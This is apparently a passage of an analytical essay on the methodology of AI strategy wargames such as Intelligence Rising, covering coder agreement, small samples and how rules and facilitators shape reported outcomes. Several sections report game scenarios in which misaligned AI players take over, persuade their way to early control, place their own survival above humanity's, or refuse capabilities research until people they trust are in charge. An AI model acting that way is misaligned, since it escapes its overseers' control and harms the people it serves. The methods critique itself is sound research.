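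That would be a middling result. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a study of conversations with an AI agent that prompts people to reflect, cites conventional benchmarks that treat a kappa of 0.65 or more as substantial agreement. The coders would next look at the five disputed runs. If four of the disagreements are about failed audits, the codebook needs a rule about audits, and the coders should test it on fresh runs because they have already discussed the old ones.

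A full table of each coder's choices is very useful for seeing where coders disagree. In *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026), two authors separately sorted 137 passages of AI-written text into six kinds of activity. They agreed on 113, or 82.5%. Expected chance agreement was 22.2%, so kappa was 0.775. Of the 24 disagreements, 15 involved the category "rule-make", which suggests that its definition was the weakest. The coders also knew which AI model had written each passage. Coders of a strategy game might likewise know who had facilitated a run, and it would be better if they didn't.

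Kappa can be low despite high agreement when an event is rare, as nuclear use is in Intelligence Rising. Suppose two coders each find nuclear use in one of 20 runs, but they pick different runs. They agree on 18 runs, or 90%. Because both say no almost every time, chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is about −0.05. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice conversations with AI, a human and a language model agreed 94.7% of the time on whether a conversation was sycophantic, but kappa was only 0.64.

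Researchers often add a prevalence-adjusted kappa, which for a yes-or-no code is twice the observed agreement minus one. It was 0.90 in the sycophancy case and would be 0.80 in the nuclear example. The nuclear value is high even though the two coders never agreed on a single case of nuclear use. With rare events, the underlying counts are more informative than any one coefficient.

### Runs that nobody wrote up

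Even perfect coders can only code runs that were recorded. Facilitators completed forms for 17 of 43 runs of Intelligence Rising. Suppose a pattern appears in 12 of those 17, or 71%. Its share of all 43 runs could be anywhere from 28% (12 of 43), if it occurred in none of the other 26, to 88% (38 of 43), if it occurred in all of them. The forms can't narrow that range without an assumption about the undocumented runs.

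The undocumented runs may differ from the documented ones. A facilitator may be more eager to write up a session in which something striking happened, or may skip the form after an exhausting one. If facilitators completed a form for half of the runs with the pattern and about a quarter of those without it, 12 documented cases would imply 24 in total. The pattern would then have occurred in 56% of all runs, and the rate among documented runs would be 15 percentage points too high.

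The facilitators' memories cover the missing runs, so it made sense to consult them, but those memories could be skewed towards the same striking sessions as the forms. It would be better to choose at random, before play begins, which runs to document fully. If the same 17 forms had come from randomly chosen runs, the usual 95% interval for the pattern's underlying rate would be about 47% to 87%. That is still wide, but the uncertainty would come only from chance, not from people's choice of which sessions to write up.

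### What small numbers allow

A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The interval is wide when the sample is small. For example, China reportedly seized Taiwan's chip factories in around a third of the most recent runs. If that means five runs out of 15, the interval is about 15% to 58%, so the seizure could be fairly unusual in the game or could happen in more than half of runs.

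Outcomes that occur in every run or in none look more certain than they are. If an event has probability p in each run, the chance that it never occurs in n runs is (1 − p)^n. An event with a 7% rate would be absent from all 43 runs about 4% of the time, which is why the limit on last-minute delays of RTAI is 7%. The same problem affects outcomes that always occur. In RAND's four runs of Robot Insurgency, all four groups wanted a back channel to China. If only 40% of such groups would want one, all four would still want one nearly 3% of the time, so a 40% rate is just inside the 95% interval.

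All these figures assume that runs are independent, meaning that once the underlying rate is known, the result of one run doesn't help predict the result of another. Runs that share a facilitator or draw players from the same circles may be too similar to be independent. If the 43 runs carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, the upper limit on the rate of an event that never happened in them would rise from 7% to about 14%.

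The intervals are also valid only if somebody chose the outcome before looking at the results. The facilitators instead looked back over the runs and listed whatever had recurred, which is reasonable for an exploratory study. But among many possible patterns, some recur by luck. If 100 unrelated events each had a 30% chance of happening in a run, about four of them would happen in more than half of 17 runs, and a facilitator would notice those four. The remedy is to treat the twelve clusters as hypotheses, write a codebook for them and count them in later runs.

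### Nuclear restraint in the archives

Political scientists have already coded old crisis games in roughly this way. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, recommend archived games for studying rare events and other topics where evidence is hard to observe. The use of nuclear weapons is one such event, as no leader has ordered it since 1945. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used declassified records of Cold War games to study why senior American officials held back from using nuclear weapons.

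Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, describes in detail how Pauly used the records of 26 political-military games that the US government held between 1958 and 1972, against both nuclear and non-nuclear opponents. After playing, the participants debated and explained their decisions at length, and staff recorded these discussions. Secrecy is less of an obstacle than it is for real crises, because censors of wargame files mostly protect facts such as weapon capabilities rather than the players' decisions.

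Records of a game can be much fuller than a facilitator's form with a short narrative. The *SIGMA I-66 Final Report* is the third volume on another crisis game of that period. A fact book came out before play, and a second volume contained the starting scenarios and the teams' messages. The third adds a commentary and a transcript of the senior participants' critique, but only extracts from the working-level players' critique.

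Pauly looked for five kinds of "talk" in these records, each tied to a reason for not using nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation counted as deterrence talk, for instance, and the absence of any tactical need counted as practicality talk. One game could contain several kinds. Deterrence talk appeared in 12 games, practicality in nine, reputation in eight, ethics in three (Ludvik later puts this at two) and precedent in one. Pauly concluded that players held back partly to avoid nuclear retaliation and partly because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

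Ludvik admires Pauly's study but considers roughly a quarter of its coding decisions debatable. In the game EPSILON 72, players saw no "real role for nuclear weapons in the limited action" they faced and doubted that a conflict would stay limited if they used them. Pauly coded the passage as deterrence, but Ludvik thinks it might have been better to code it as both deterrence and practicality. In the game DETEX, players could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks, although the designers had tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive as possible. Pauly coded this as ambiguous, but Ludvik finds practicality a plausible code.

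Accepting both suggestions could raise practicality from nine games to 11, just below deterrence at 12, so the order of the leading reasons is uncertain. Chance adds to this uncertainty. Even if the archive is treated as a random sample, the 95% interval for 12 out of 26 is about 29% to 65%. The gap between deterrence and ethics is more reliable because it is too large for a few disputed passages to close.

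The meaning of that gap is less clear. Ludvik takes the scarcity of ethical talk as evidence that few policymakers felt a moral taboo against nuclear weapons. But a count of talk captures only what people say aloud. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study of RAND's political-military games of the 1950s, treats the physical play of the games as essential to understanding their ethics. Officials who think a nuclear strike would be monstrous may still argue against it on tactical grounds, because that is how people in their profession argue. Researchers who code records of AI strategy games would have the same difficulty when a team playing a company cites legal risk in declining to build autonomous weapons.

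Pauly's games also started from different crises. Ludvik points out that the appendix describes one of them, POLEX I, only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, in which NATO did not intervene, it is unsurprising that the players used no nuclear weapons. Letchford and colleagues point out more generally that archived games almost never repeat exactly the same scenario and starting conditions, which rules out valid tests of statistical significance. Intelligence Rising games do share a starting point and core rules, but their records are thin.

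The archive is also missing some runs. According to Tecott's *Article Review 157* (2022), Lin-Greenberg and colleagues warn of biases in how organisers designed games, what they recorded and what governments later released. A sample's end date can matter too. Two years after Pauly's sample ends, players in an American game responded to a Soviet invasion of Iran by using 54 of the 85 nuclear weapons that the game's White House had authorised, according to the National Security Archive's *1974 U.S. War Game Launched 54 Nuclear Weapons in Iran* (2015). The Soviet team replied with conventional forces only. One such game would not overturn the counts from 26 others, but it shows that players in these exercises sometimes went much further.

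Despite these problems, Pauly's study can be checked, because he published the excerpts and his codings in an online appendix. Ludvik could therefore reread the passages and disagree about particular games. The AI strategy games so far lack such an appendix, so readers can't do the same with a statement that defections are common.

### Language models as coders

Coding by hand is slow, and a four-hour session with four teams talking at once produces a lot to read. Language models can read it cheaply, and several recent studies have measured how well they match human coders, mostly on material other than games.

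The closest material to a strategy game is in *An Application of Large Language Models to Coding Negotiation Transcripts* (2024), which used transcripts of simulated negotiations. The model matched the human codes only 30% of the time when its training examples were idealised sentences, and 70% when they were five real coded transcripts. Adjustments and a switch to Claude 3, which is now far out of date, raised the match to 73%. On transcripts from two other simulations, it fell to 65%. A codebook and examples tuned on one game may therefore need more work before they suit another.

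Some of the mismatches were probably human errors. New human coders who reviewed the disputed items agreed with the model 68% of the time. The study therefore estimates the model's true accuracy at 91%, roughly the original 73% plus 68% of the remaining 27%. This is a generous estimate because it assumes the model was right whenever its answer matched the original coders'.

Newer models agree more closely with human labels. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) examines how sixty language models behave when a user pushes back in a chat. Six models coded 198 transcripts, none of which had supplied examples for the codebook, and reached kappas of 0.84 to 0.91 with the author's labels. The human labels again contained errors, and the author reviewed and corrected a first pass before a second person coded the material independently. On the code for whether a reply showed empathy, the author's agreement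 with that person was 0.33 with the uncorrected labels and 0.83 with the corrected ones.

High figures like these need a human comparison. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) criticizes several evaluations for not reporting how well the human coders agreed with each other, which makes a model's score hard to interpret. The choice of test items can also inflate the score. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* tested its two model coders only on items where two humans had agreed, which leaves out most of the borderline cases. The models then labelled all 17,930 turns of conversation, and the researchers used the agreement between them as a further check. That catches random errors, but two models trained on similar text could easily make the same mistakes.

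*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) applies two more demanding tests to messages that players sent each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The first is that a machine's coding should differ from a human's no more than two humans' codings differ from each other. The second is that the study's conclusions should be the same whichever coding is used. The coder was a rule-based program, but the tests also suit language models. On the players' strategies, the program reached a kappa of 0.76 with the human reference, while the two humans reached 0.60 with each other. This comparison somewhat favours the program, because the reference was a cleaned-up version of the human codes and the 0.60 was measured before the cleaning. The program met the first test on ten of 13 codes. On one rare code, players'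 predictions of what others would do, agreement was no better than chance for either the program or the humans, so the researchers declined to interpret it.

An organiser of AI strategy games who wanted to use a language model would first need transcripts, including the private conversations, and a more explicit codebook. The humanitarian study cites earlier work that recommends spelling out what trained human coders would infer, and having the model explain its reasoning before it assigns a label. "Agreement broken" might become "a party does research that the text of the agreement prohibits, whether or not another team learns of it". It would then cost very little to code all the runs again under each of the four definitions in the table above, and researchers could report how much the rate of broken agreements depends on the definition.

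## How much of a pattern is written into the rules?

The rules of Intelligence Rising favour some of the outcomes its facilitators report, and a table of recurring patterns by Gruetzemacher and colleagues makes it fairly easy to see which ones. The table groups 25 trends into twelve clusters. For 22 of the trends, it lists a "relevant gameplay mechanic / asset", meaning a rule or game component that bears on the trend.

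An entry doesn't prove that the rule caused the trend, because a rule can guarantee an outcome, make it more likely or only make it possible. The rules may also have contributed to a trend whose cell is empty. One of the three empty cells is for the trend that full nationalisation is acceptable in China but not in the West, yet facilitators make an American team pass extra checks before it can nationalise a company. If there were two such checks, each with a 60% chance of success (an invented number), 36% of American attempts would succeed. A Chinese team that faced no checks would always succeed, so the two countries would differ even if their players tried equally often. Another empty cell is for the trend that China is steadier than the United States, but the game has regular American elections and the table lists no comparable source of upheaval for China.

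### Slow governments and disruptive elections

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for states unless governments act early. They report that companies outpace governments in most runs. Given that design, the players' part in this result was that the government teams rarely acted early enough.

Several rules make early action hard. The online version has "concerns", harmful consequences of AI applications that players can try to reduce. If nobody deals with a concern, it lowers the shared score for global stability. A government gets two policy actions per turn however many concerns there are, while companies can keep expanding their research capacity. The teams also move simultaneously in two-year turns, so a government that waits to see a new product can't respond until the next turn, two years later.

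Suppose new products create two concerns in the first turn, three in the second, four in the third and five in the fourth, and that one policy action resolves one concern. These numbers are invented. If the American and Chinese governments each spend one action per turn on concerns, they resolve eight of the 14, and six remain after four turns. If they spend all their actions on concerns, four per turn between them, only one remains. The players' priorities matter, but even two fully committed governments start to fall behind in the fourth turn.

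Elections are a simpler case. Dice decide them every second turn. Suppose a run starts with a Democratic president and every election is a coin toss. In a run with two elections, a Republican will take over from a Democrat 75% of the time. These handovers usually disrupt earlier agreements, and the dice determine how often they happen. The players decide what the new president does, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues found varied a lot.

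The US teams' preoccupation with elections depends on another detail of the same rule. The roll factors in conditions such as the economy and civil unrest, so a team can improve its odds by using actions on them. If the roll ignored those conditions, campaigning would waste an action and most teams would probably stop.

### Broken treaties and secret projects

In the game's optional defection check, the facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply. This raises the possibility of cheating with players who might not have considered it, and gives every party a separate chance to break the agreement. If each party independently complies 80% of the time, a treaty fails 36% of the time with two parties and 59% with all four teams (1 − 0.8⁴). The report that "usually there is at least one defection" is therefore consistent with players usually keeping their word.

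The check also builds in the assumption that weak monitoring makes cheating easier. The facilitators' lesson that good outcomes need strict verification may well be right, but it is partly a premise of the game. When players wrote a strict treaty and it held, that was partly because of the rule.

For the finding that teams deceive each other in most runs, the table lists the rule that allows secret actions. A company team is usually two or three people, with no employees who might object or talk to a newspaper unless the facilitator invents them. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, by contrast, a whistleblower leaks a memo about a misaligned model to the *New York Times*, and the backlash helps push the government to tighten its control. A game could include this risk by giving each secret project a chance of leaking. At 20% per turn (again invented), a three-turn project would leak about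 half the time, and players might think harder before starting one.

### Racing, alliances and chips

The designers deliberately built some rivalry into the game. In the first structured version, each team had a limited amount of AI "talent" and rolled one die for each unit it assigned to a project. Avin and colleagues say they added this scarcity to explore competition, and that the adversarial tension it creates drives players towards more creative solutions. The online version gave each team formal victory conditions. States can win through soft, hard or cyber power, so it is unsurprising that they accumulate all three. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain tends to be another's loss even though no rule requires it.

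The choice of teams partly explains the alliances between companies and states. With one government and one company from each of two countries, there are three ways to form two pairs: each government with its own country's company, each government with the other country's company, or the two governments together and the two companies together. If teams paired up at random, they would divide by nationality a third of the time. The facilitators' descriptions suggest that this happens much more often, so the players' own expectations probably explain most of the pattern. But the choice of teams also rules out other possibilities, such as a European government mediating between the two sides.

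The designers can defend the small set of roles by pointing to the free-form years, when they tried many others. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that actors without AI research capacity or direct authority over it had few useful actions and rarely changed the outcome. This is reasonable evidence, but the facilitators who decided what those actors could achieve presumably shared the designers' view of who matters.

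A change in the rules may also have affected how often China seized Taiwan's chip factories in the most recent runs. At a participant's request, the designers created a new mechanism for computing power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues present it as a response to how important computing power already was in the game. But if some of the recent runs used it, it would have drawn players' attention to chips when chips were also becoming more prominent in the news. How much the loss of Taiwan hurts American companies also depends on assumptions. The facilitators had assumed that new TSMC factories in Arizona would open in 2026 or 2027, but they later noted that 2028 was more likely, which would make the loss worse than it was in the game.

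### The safety roll

The final safety roll is the clearest case of a rule producing a pattern, because it comes after the players' last decision. One unsafe system is enough for a bad ending, so if k teams deploy systems that are each safe with probability p, the run ends well with probability pᵏ. With the illustrative p = 0.7 used earlier, that is 70% for one team and 34% for three, whatever the players think about safety. To match one team's 70%, three teams would each need a system with almost an 89% chance of being safe.

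This result depends on two assumptions. Separate rolls treat the failures as independent, but companies that use similar training methods and the same published safety research might well succeed or fail together. The rule also assumes that safe systems can't contain an unsafe one. Changing either assumption changes the lesson:

| Rule for the ending, with p = 0.7 | One deployer | Two deployers | Three deployers |
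|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rolls; one unsafe system spoils the ending | 70% | 49% | 34% |
| One roll shared by all systems | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Separate rolls; one safe system saves the ending | 70% | 91% | 97% |

Under the last rule, a close finish would be the safest way to end the game. A group could play the same four hours and learn, depending on the rule, either that several deployers are dangerous or that they protect each other. The actual rule isn't arbitrary, since an unsafe RTAI might do irreversible damage before anybody could stop it, but that argument rests on claims about AI, and the dice rolls provide no further evidence for it.

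The overall share of good endings is just as sensitive to p. Suppose one team deploys in 40% of runs, two teams in another 40% and three in the remaining 20%. About 54% of runs end well if p is 0.7, and about 83% if p is 0.9. A facilitator's estimate of the odds can therefore affect how a run ends more than anything the players did in the final turn.

### Starting positions and the AI's goals

A starting position can determine the outcome as much as a rule does. The AI Futures Project gives three forecasts as its reasons for starting in April 2027: governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before somebody automates AI research engineering, no AI company is likely to become secure enough to stop China, and the race appears to be tightening. All three are disputable, but the exercise can't test them because play begins after they have come true.

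The exercise also fixes the pace of progress. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in a session with about a dozen people. Each half-hour round represented a few months, and the AI's abilities grew at the speed forecast in *AI 2027*. Dice set the AI's starting values. Adler's character was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose.

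How often AI takes over depends partly on the distribution of goals an AI player can draw, so a takeover rate means very little without that distribution. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60% of runs have a misaligned AI, which takes over in two thirds of them, and that an aligned AI never takes over. AI then takes over in 40% of all runs. If the organisers halve the share of misaligned draws, the figure falls to 20%, even though the human players behave exactly as before.

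Two variants of the exercise gave opposite results. In "Plan A", the US government was much more worried about AI and much more competent than the organisers expect it to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both an existential catastrophe and American dominance in AI unacceptable. The other human players acted roughly as the organisers expect their real counterparts would, and the AIs won easily.

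A player who took part in both runs attributed the difference to bargaining power. If the United States proposes a pause and China refuses, the United States can return to a race it will probably win, so China accepts almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In Plan A, China could not persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. When China proposes the pause, as in Optimal China, it has little to offer an American government willing to risk an AI takeover. This imbalance comes largely from the starting position. In the AI Futures Project's published scenario, China has only about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power in mid-2026.

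Two runs can't isolate the effect of which government was cautious. The draw of the AI's goals could also have differed, and in Optimal China it produced an AI that sought power within some ethical limits. That run started about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. One organiser thought a bolder Chinese team might have done better. The player also wasn't sure real AIs would be as persuasive as those in these exercises, where persuasion can give them control quite early.

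### When a game and a scenario inform each other

The AI Futures Project says the exercises that informed *AI 2027* forced its writers to be concrete and gave them "a much better sense of the strategic landscape". Later runs start from that scenario, so an assumption can pass from the early exercises into the scenario and then back into later runs.

For example, suppose the designers of some early runs believe that AI companies have weak security, and China steals a model in 60% of those runs. The scenario's writers sensibly include the theft because it was the more common outcome. Later runs start from that scenario, so the theft has happened in 100% of them, even though nobody has learned anything new about security.

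The number of runs can be misleading for the same reason. The AI Futures Project summarizes results from over 30 runs, but if those include the 25 or so that informed the scenario, most of them also helped shape it.

It is still reasonable to improve a scenario with games and then use it to explore what might happen next. The AI Futures Project offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. A run that started from one of those and ended in a similar way would be a much better check than another run from April 2027.

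### What the rules leave open

A game can also include a rule because it is true, such as holding American presidential elections every four years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite history to support their assumption that governments are slow. Regulators took roughly a century to bring deaths from car accidents close to their lowest level, and social media went unregulated for over a decade. The designers deliberately made AI progress fast in the game, but later found "to our chagrin" that it had been surprisingly accurate.

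In these cases, though, the evidence is the history of car safety or the progress of AI. Playing the game 43 times doesn't make it any more likely that regulators are slow. Runs are more informative when several plausible assumptions interact, because the consequences can be hard to foresee. In Optimal China, missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then mattered even more, because a month of its chip production was now a larger share of what remained.

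Players can also act against what a rule seems to encourage. In two runs of the same exercise, AIs made decisions that the draw of goals didn't dictate. In one, they refused to build superintelligence because they didn't think they could control it, even though all of them were misaligned and a rapid takeover seemed likely. In the other, the American AI refused to do any more capabilities research until people it trusted were in charge.

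In Intelligence Rising, the best example of a result the rules didn't force is that no team accepted the facilitator's offer to delay RTAI for safety reasons. But the safety roll may have made the offer less attractive than it sounds. Suppose a team can raise its system's chance of being safe from 70% to 90% by waiting a turn, but a rival with a 70% system catches up in the meantime. If the team deploys immediately, the run ends well 70% of the time. If it waits and both deploy, the run ends well 63% of the time. The delay helps only if the rival also uses the time to reach 90%, which raises the chance to 81%. A team that cared only about safety could therefore have good reason to refuse unless its rival agreed to wait too.

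### Changing a rule to see what survives

Researchers can directly test how much a rule contributes to a pattern by changing the rule and seeing whether the pattern remains, ideally with groups randomly assigned to each version.

| Reported pattern | Change to the rules | Result that would implicate the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Governments fall behind companies | Four policy actions per government instead of two | Governments keep up with new concerns |
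| US teams are preoccupied with elections | Players' actions no longer affect the roll | Teams stop spending actions on elections |
| Parties break agreements | The facilitator never asks about cheating | Defections become rare |
| Teams deceive each other | Secret projects can leak | Teams keep more of their promises |
| Close finishes end badly | All systems share one safety roll | The number of deployers stops mattering |

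For the safety roll, an organiser could do part of this test by recalculating the endings of old runs from their final positions. That would show the mechanical effect of the rule, but the organiser would need new sessions to learn whether players who knew about the shared roll would also race differently.

The designers have already changed several rules for other reasons, so outcomes under the old and new rules can be roughly compared. In the first structured version, the growing number of research options overwhelmed players, and some chose at random. Avin and colleagues called this "to some extent an artefact of the game mechanics", though they thought it might also reflect a real problem. The designers later simplified the technology tree to two lanes, and the problem is not among the 25 trends from the online version. The old tree seems to have been largely responsible.

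A similar comparison suggests that racing, at least, doesn't depend on the game's formal victory conditions. Before those were added, Avin and colleagues reported that players in almost all games kept putting all the resources they could into more advanced AI, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved dangerous. But they had played only a small number of structured games by then, and those games already included scarce talent and two rival countries.

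A third comparison is available but unpublished. Facilitators found that government players struggled to invent effective policies, and a rule that makes players write policies from scratch could easily cause this. The runs that Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded used a "policy tree" that draws on research into how to govern advanced AI. If governments acted earlier and more inventively in those runs, part of the slowness reported in the other runs came from the rule.

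## How much depends on who runs the game and who plays it?

Two runs with the same rules can end differently because different people ran or played them. The Atlantic Council's *Pathologies of Obfuscation* (2021) observes, in discussing games about cyber conflict, that every facilitator and player controls part of a wargame's outcome. These people add noise to a count of outcomes if they vary from run to run, but if they are much alike in every run, they can bias the count in one direction, and more runs with similar people won't reveal the bias.

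### Three people in four roles

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher helped design Intelligence Rising, facilitated all 43 runs, supplied the recollections behind the findings and, with Saeri, wrote the paper. The three have doctorates in philosophy of science, computer science and information systems, but are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the problem among the study's limitations and write that designers who also facilitate are "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions".

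The person running the game can influence the outcome through many small rulings on free-text policy actions, which make up most of the decisions in the game. These actions range from speculative AI research to relations between great powers, and nobody is an expert in all of these subjects. A computer scientist running the game might be hard to convince about a research breakthrough but fairly generous about a treaty.

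Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention that the three facilitators sometimes differed on how to resolve the nationalisation of a company and how to determine the safety of an advanced AI system. Suppose a US team announces that it is taking over Microsoft. One facilitator might ask only whether Congress would go along, while another might also let the company challenge the plan in court, with a separate roll. The plan is then less likely to succeed under the second facilitator, so a count of nationalisations partly measures how strict the facilitators were. Differences over safety matter even more, since they change the odds in the final roll.

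Narration is harder to spot in a record. If a new product puts many people out of work, one facilitator might describe riots and another a dip in the president's approval. A US team that has just heard about riots will probably spend its next action on unemployment instead of AI safety. Some close finishes also follow the publication of a breakthrough in basic research. The breakthrough may be a team's earlier work, but if the facilitator introduced it as an independent discovery, the close finish is largely the facilitator's doing.

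SIGNAL, the wargame about three fictional countries, avoids human adjudication for this reason. Letchford and colleagues wanted to rule out intentional and unintentional bias, so fixed rules decide what every move achieves. They also recommend limiting contact between researchers and players, since a researcher can accidentally reveal the expected result. The drawback of fixed rules is that players must choose from a short menu of actions. If an AI strategy game lets players invent a treaty or a scholarship scheme, somebody has to judge its effects.

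### Comparing notes

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising shared what they learned from their sessions with each other and made small changes to the rules and materials. This is good practice for a teaching game, and it probably made their rulings more consistent. But it also meant later runs were not independent of earlier ones, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge.

Suppose that in 2021 Avin lets a last-minute cyberattack succeed and tells the other two that it made for a memorable ending. They become a little more willing to allow such attacks, and their players, seeing the attacks work, try more. By 2024 all three remember last-minute thefts as common. Their agreement looks like confirmation from three separate series of games, although much of it results from one ruling.

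Of the 43 runs, nine had two facilitators and one had all three. If each facilitator had written an account of the session before talking to the others, these ten runs would have provided 12 pairs of accounts to compare. However, the 17 completed forms cover 17 different runs, so no jointly run session seems to have two. Such pairs would show how reliably facilitators notice and remember the same events, but not how differently they adjudicate, because they had settled the rulings together. To measure that, an organiser could ask each facilitator to rule separately on the same 20 written moves, which wouldn't require players.

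### A safety-minded pool of players

At least 39 of the 43 runs included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. These people made up more than half of the players in at least 25 runs. In ten of those runs, most players already worked in these fields, and in the other 15, most were in training. Groups found the game by word of mouth. The five conference runs were all at events of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members often regard AI as a grave risk. Players across the series tended to be young, well educated, affluent and from Europe or North America.

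According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, players who know the field make more realistic moves. How their knowledge affects the frequency of races is less clear. Players who worry about AI may work harder for a treaty than real leaders would, which would make races too rare in the game. But they also know the story in which a race ends in disaster, and they may act it out because they believe companies behave that way. The facilitators noticed that players became more knowledgeable over the years and that knowledgeable players tended to focus a game on the harder aspects of races and coordination. This suggests that expertise makes these themes more prominent, but not that it makes the endings better or worse.

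Having young players could also make escalation either more or less likely. Few of them have had to get a policy through a legislature, so they might order a blockade more readily than a real president would. But a wargame about a nuclear crisis offers some evidence that they might be more cautious. In it, 580 people played in 115 small groups, each acting as a national security cabinet. In the first, milder scenario, only two of the 13 groups with an average age in the twenties put their nuclear forces on alert, compared with 11 of the 23 groups that averaged 50 or over. Age made little difference in the more violent second scenario, with 10 of 13 young groups and 13 of 15 older ones going on alert. A young pool of players might therefore make an AI strategy game less prone to escalation, at least early in a crisis.

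The lack of Chinese players is a particular problem for findings about alliances. If Western players overestimate Beijing's control over Tencent, the two will act as one bloc more often in the game than they would in reality. If the players also imagine the Chinese government as unusually cautious about AI, a safety agreement will look easier to reach. The list of runs includes one for a student group in Singapore and none for a client in China, so nobody can compare how Chinese and Western groups play the same roles.

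Relationships between players may also matter. Participants in the conference runs did not know each other beforehand, whereas the other 38 runs were for existing groups such as classes or colleagues. Colleagues might keep their promises because they will meet again at work, or they might betray each other more readily than strangers would because everybody knows it's only a game.

### A safety advocate in almost every run, but no delay

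At least one team champions AI safety in almost every run, yet no team delayed RTAI because of imminent safety concerns. If players act on their own views, this is a strong result, because the players were unusually worried about AI and leaders who worry less would presumably be even less likely to delay.

But players are acting as somebody else. A player who would personally postpone deployment may believe that the head of a technology company would not, and play the role accordingly. In that case, the absence of delays reflects what this community believes about technology companies, and players with a higher opinion of them might sometimes delay. The advocacy is ambiguous too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that it could reflect players' personal biases or a cynical attempt to gain soft power, and the advocate may also be on a different team from the one about to deploy.

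Organisers could tell these explanations apart by asking the deploying team after the game what they would have done themselves and what they think a real company would do. If most players answer "wait" to the first question and "deploy" to the second, the result comes mainly from what they believe about companies.

Four runs were for AI companies, whose staff should know more about how their employers make such decisions. No team waited in those runs either. But four runs is a very small sample, and the staff may have been playing governments when the choice came up.

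### Which facilitator had which audience

The facilitators worked with different audiences, so if one facilitator's sessions produced more treaties than another's, the difference could come from the audience rather than the facilitator. The table below counts how facilitators and types of client overlap, using the paper's appendix, which lists both for every run. A run with several facilitators counts once in each of their columns, so the three columns add up to more than 43.

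| Audience | Runs | Avin | Fox | Gruetzemacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University course | 7 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Think tank or NGO | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Non-academic training course | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Student group | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Conference | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| AI company | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Academic group | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Insurance company | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All runs | 43 | 20 | 19 | 15 |

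Gruetzemacher ran none of the seven games for university courses but helped to run four of the five conference games. Suppose players signed a treaty in four of the conference runs but only one of the university runs (invented numbers). The effective altruists at the conferences might be keener on treaties than students are, or Gruetzemacher might be more willing than other facilitators to let negotiations succeed. The audience is a confound, meaning something that varies along with the supposed cause (here, the facilitator), so the effects of the two can't be told apart. Only one conference run took place without Gruetzemacher, which is too few to separate them.

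The fairest comparison is between the seven runs for think tanks and NGOs. Each had one facilitator, and they divide fairly evenly, with two for Avin, three for Fox and two for Gruetzemacher. There are still far too few runs to separate a facilitator's influence from chance. If treaties occurred in exactly two of Avin's and Gruetzemacher's four runs, both treaties would fall under the same facilitator a third of the time by chance alone.

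Remote play is another confound, along with the type of audience. The appendix describes eight runs as remote, and Gruetzemacher ran seven of them. The facilitators found that players in online sessions were often less engaged and less creative. They did not think this directly affected the stories that emerged, but any effect would be hard to separate from the effect of Gruetzemacher running the game.

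The date of a run is also correlated with who facilitated it. Fox alone ran all five games from December 2023 onwards, and ran or helped to run 11 of the last 15. This makes it harder to explain why China seized Taiwan's chip factories in around a third of the most recent games. Players could have begun to care more about chips, but the result could also reflect how Fox resolves a Chinese invasion or the greater knowledge of recent players.

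### How much information 43 runs contain

Statisticians call groups of similar observations, such as runs with the same facilitator, clusters. They measure how much information the similarity costs with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of runs in a cluster, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same cluster. If ρ is zero, sharing a facilitator makes no difference and the design effect is 1. If ρ is 1, all the runs in a cluster have the same outcome, so each cluster provides as much information as one run. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would contain the same information.

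The 43 runs of Intelligence Rising average about 14 for each of the three facilitators, if each joint run is assigned to only one of them. With a correlation of 0.1 between runs led by the same facilitator, the design effect is about 2.3, so the 43 runs provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. For an outcome seen in half of the runs, the 95% margin of error grows from 15 percentage points to about 23.

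Differences between facilitators don't have to be extreme to produce a correlation of 0.1. For an outcome that occurs in half of all runs, the three facilitators' underlying rates would be roughly 34%, 50% and 66%. Differences of that size seem plausible when they decide what a treaty or an attack achieves.

| Correlation (ρ) | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | Upper 95% limit for an event never seen |
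|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 43 | 7% |
| 0.02 | 1.3 | 34 | 8% |
| 0.06 | 1.8 | 24 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 5.0 | 9 | 29% |

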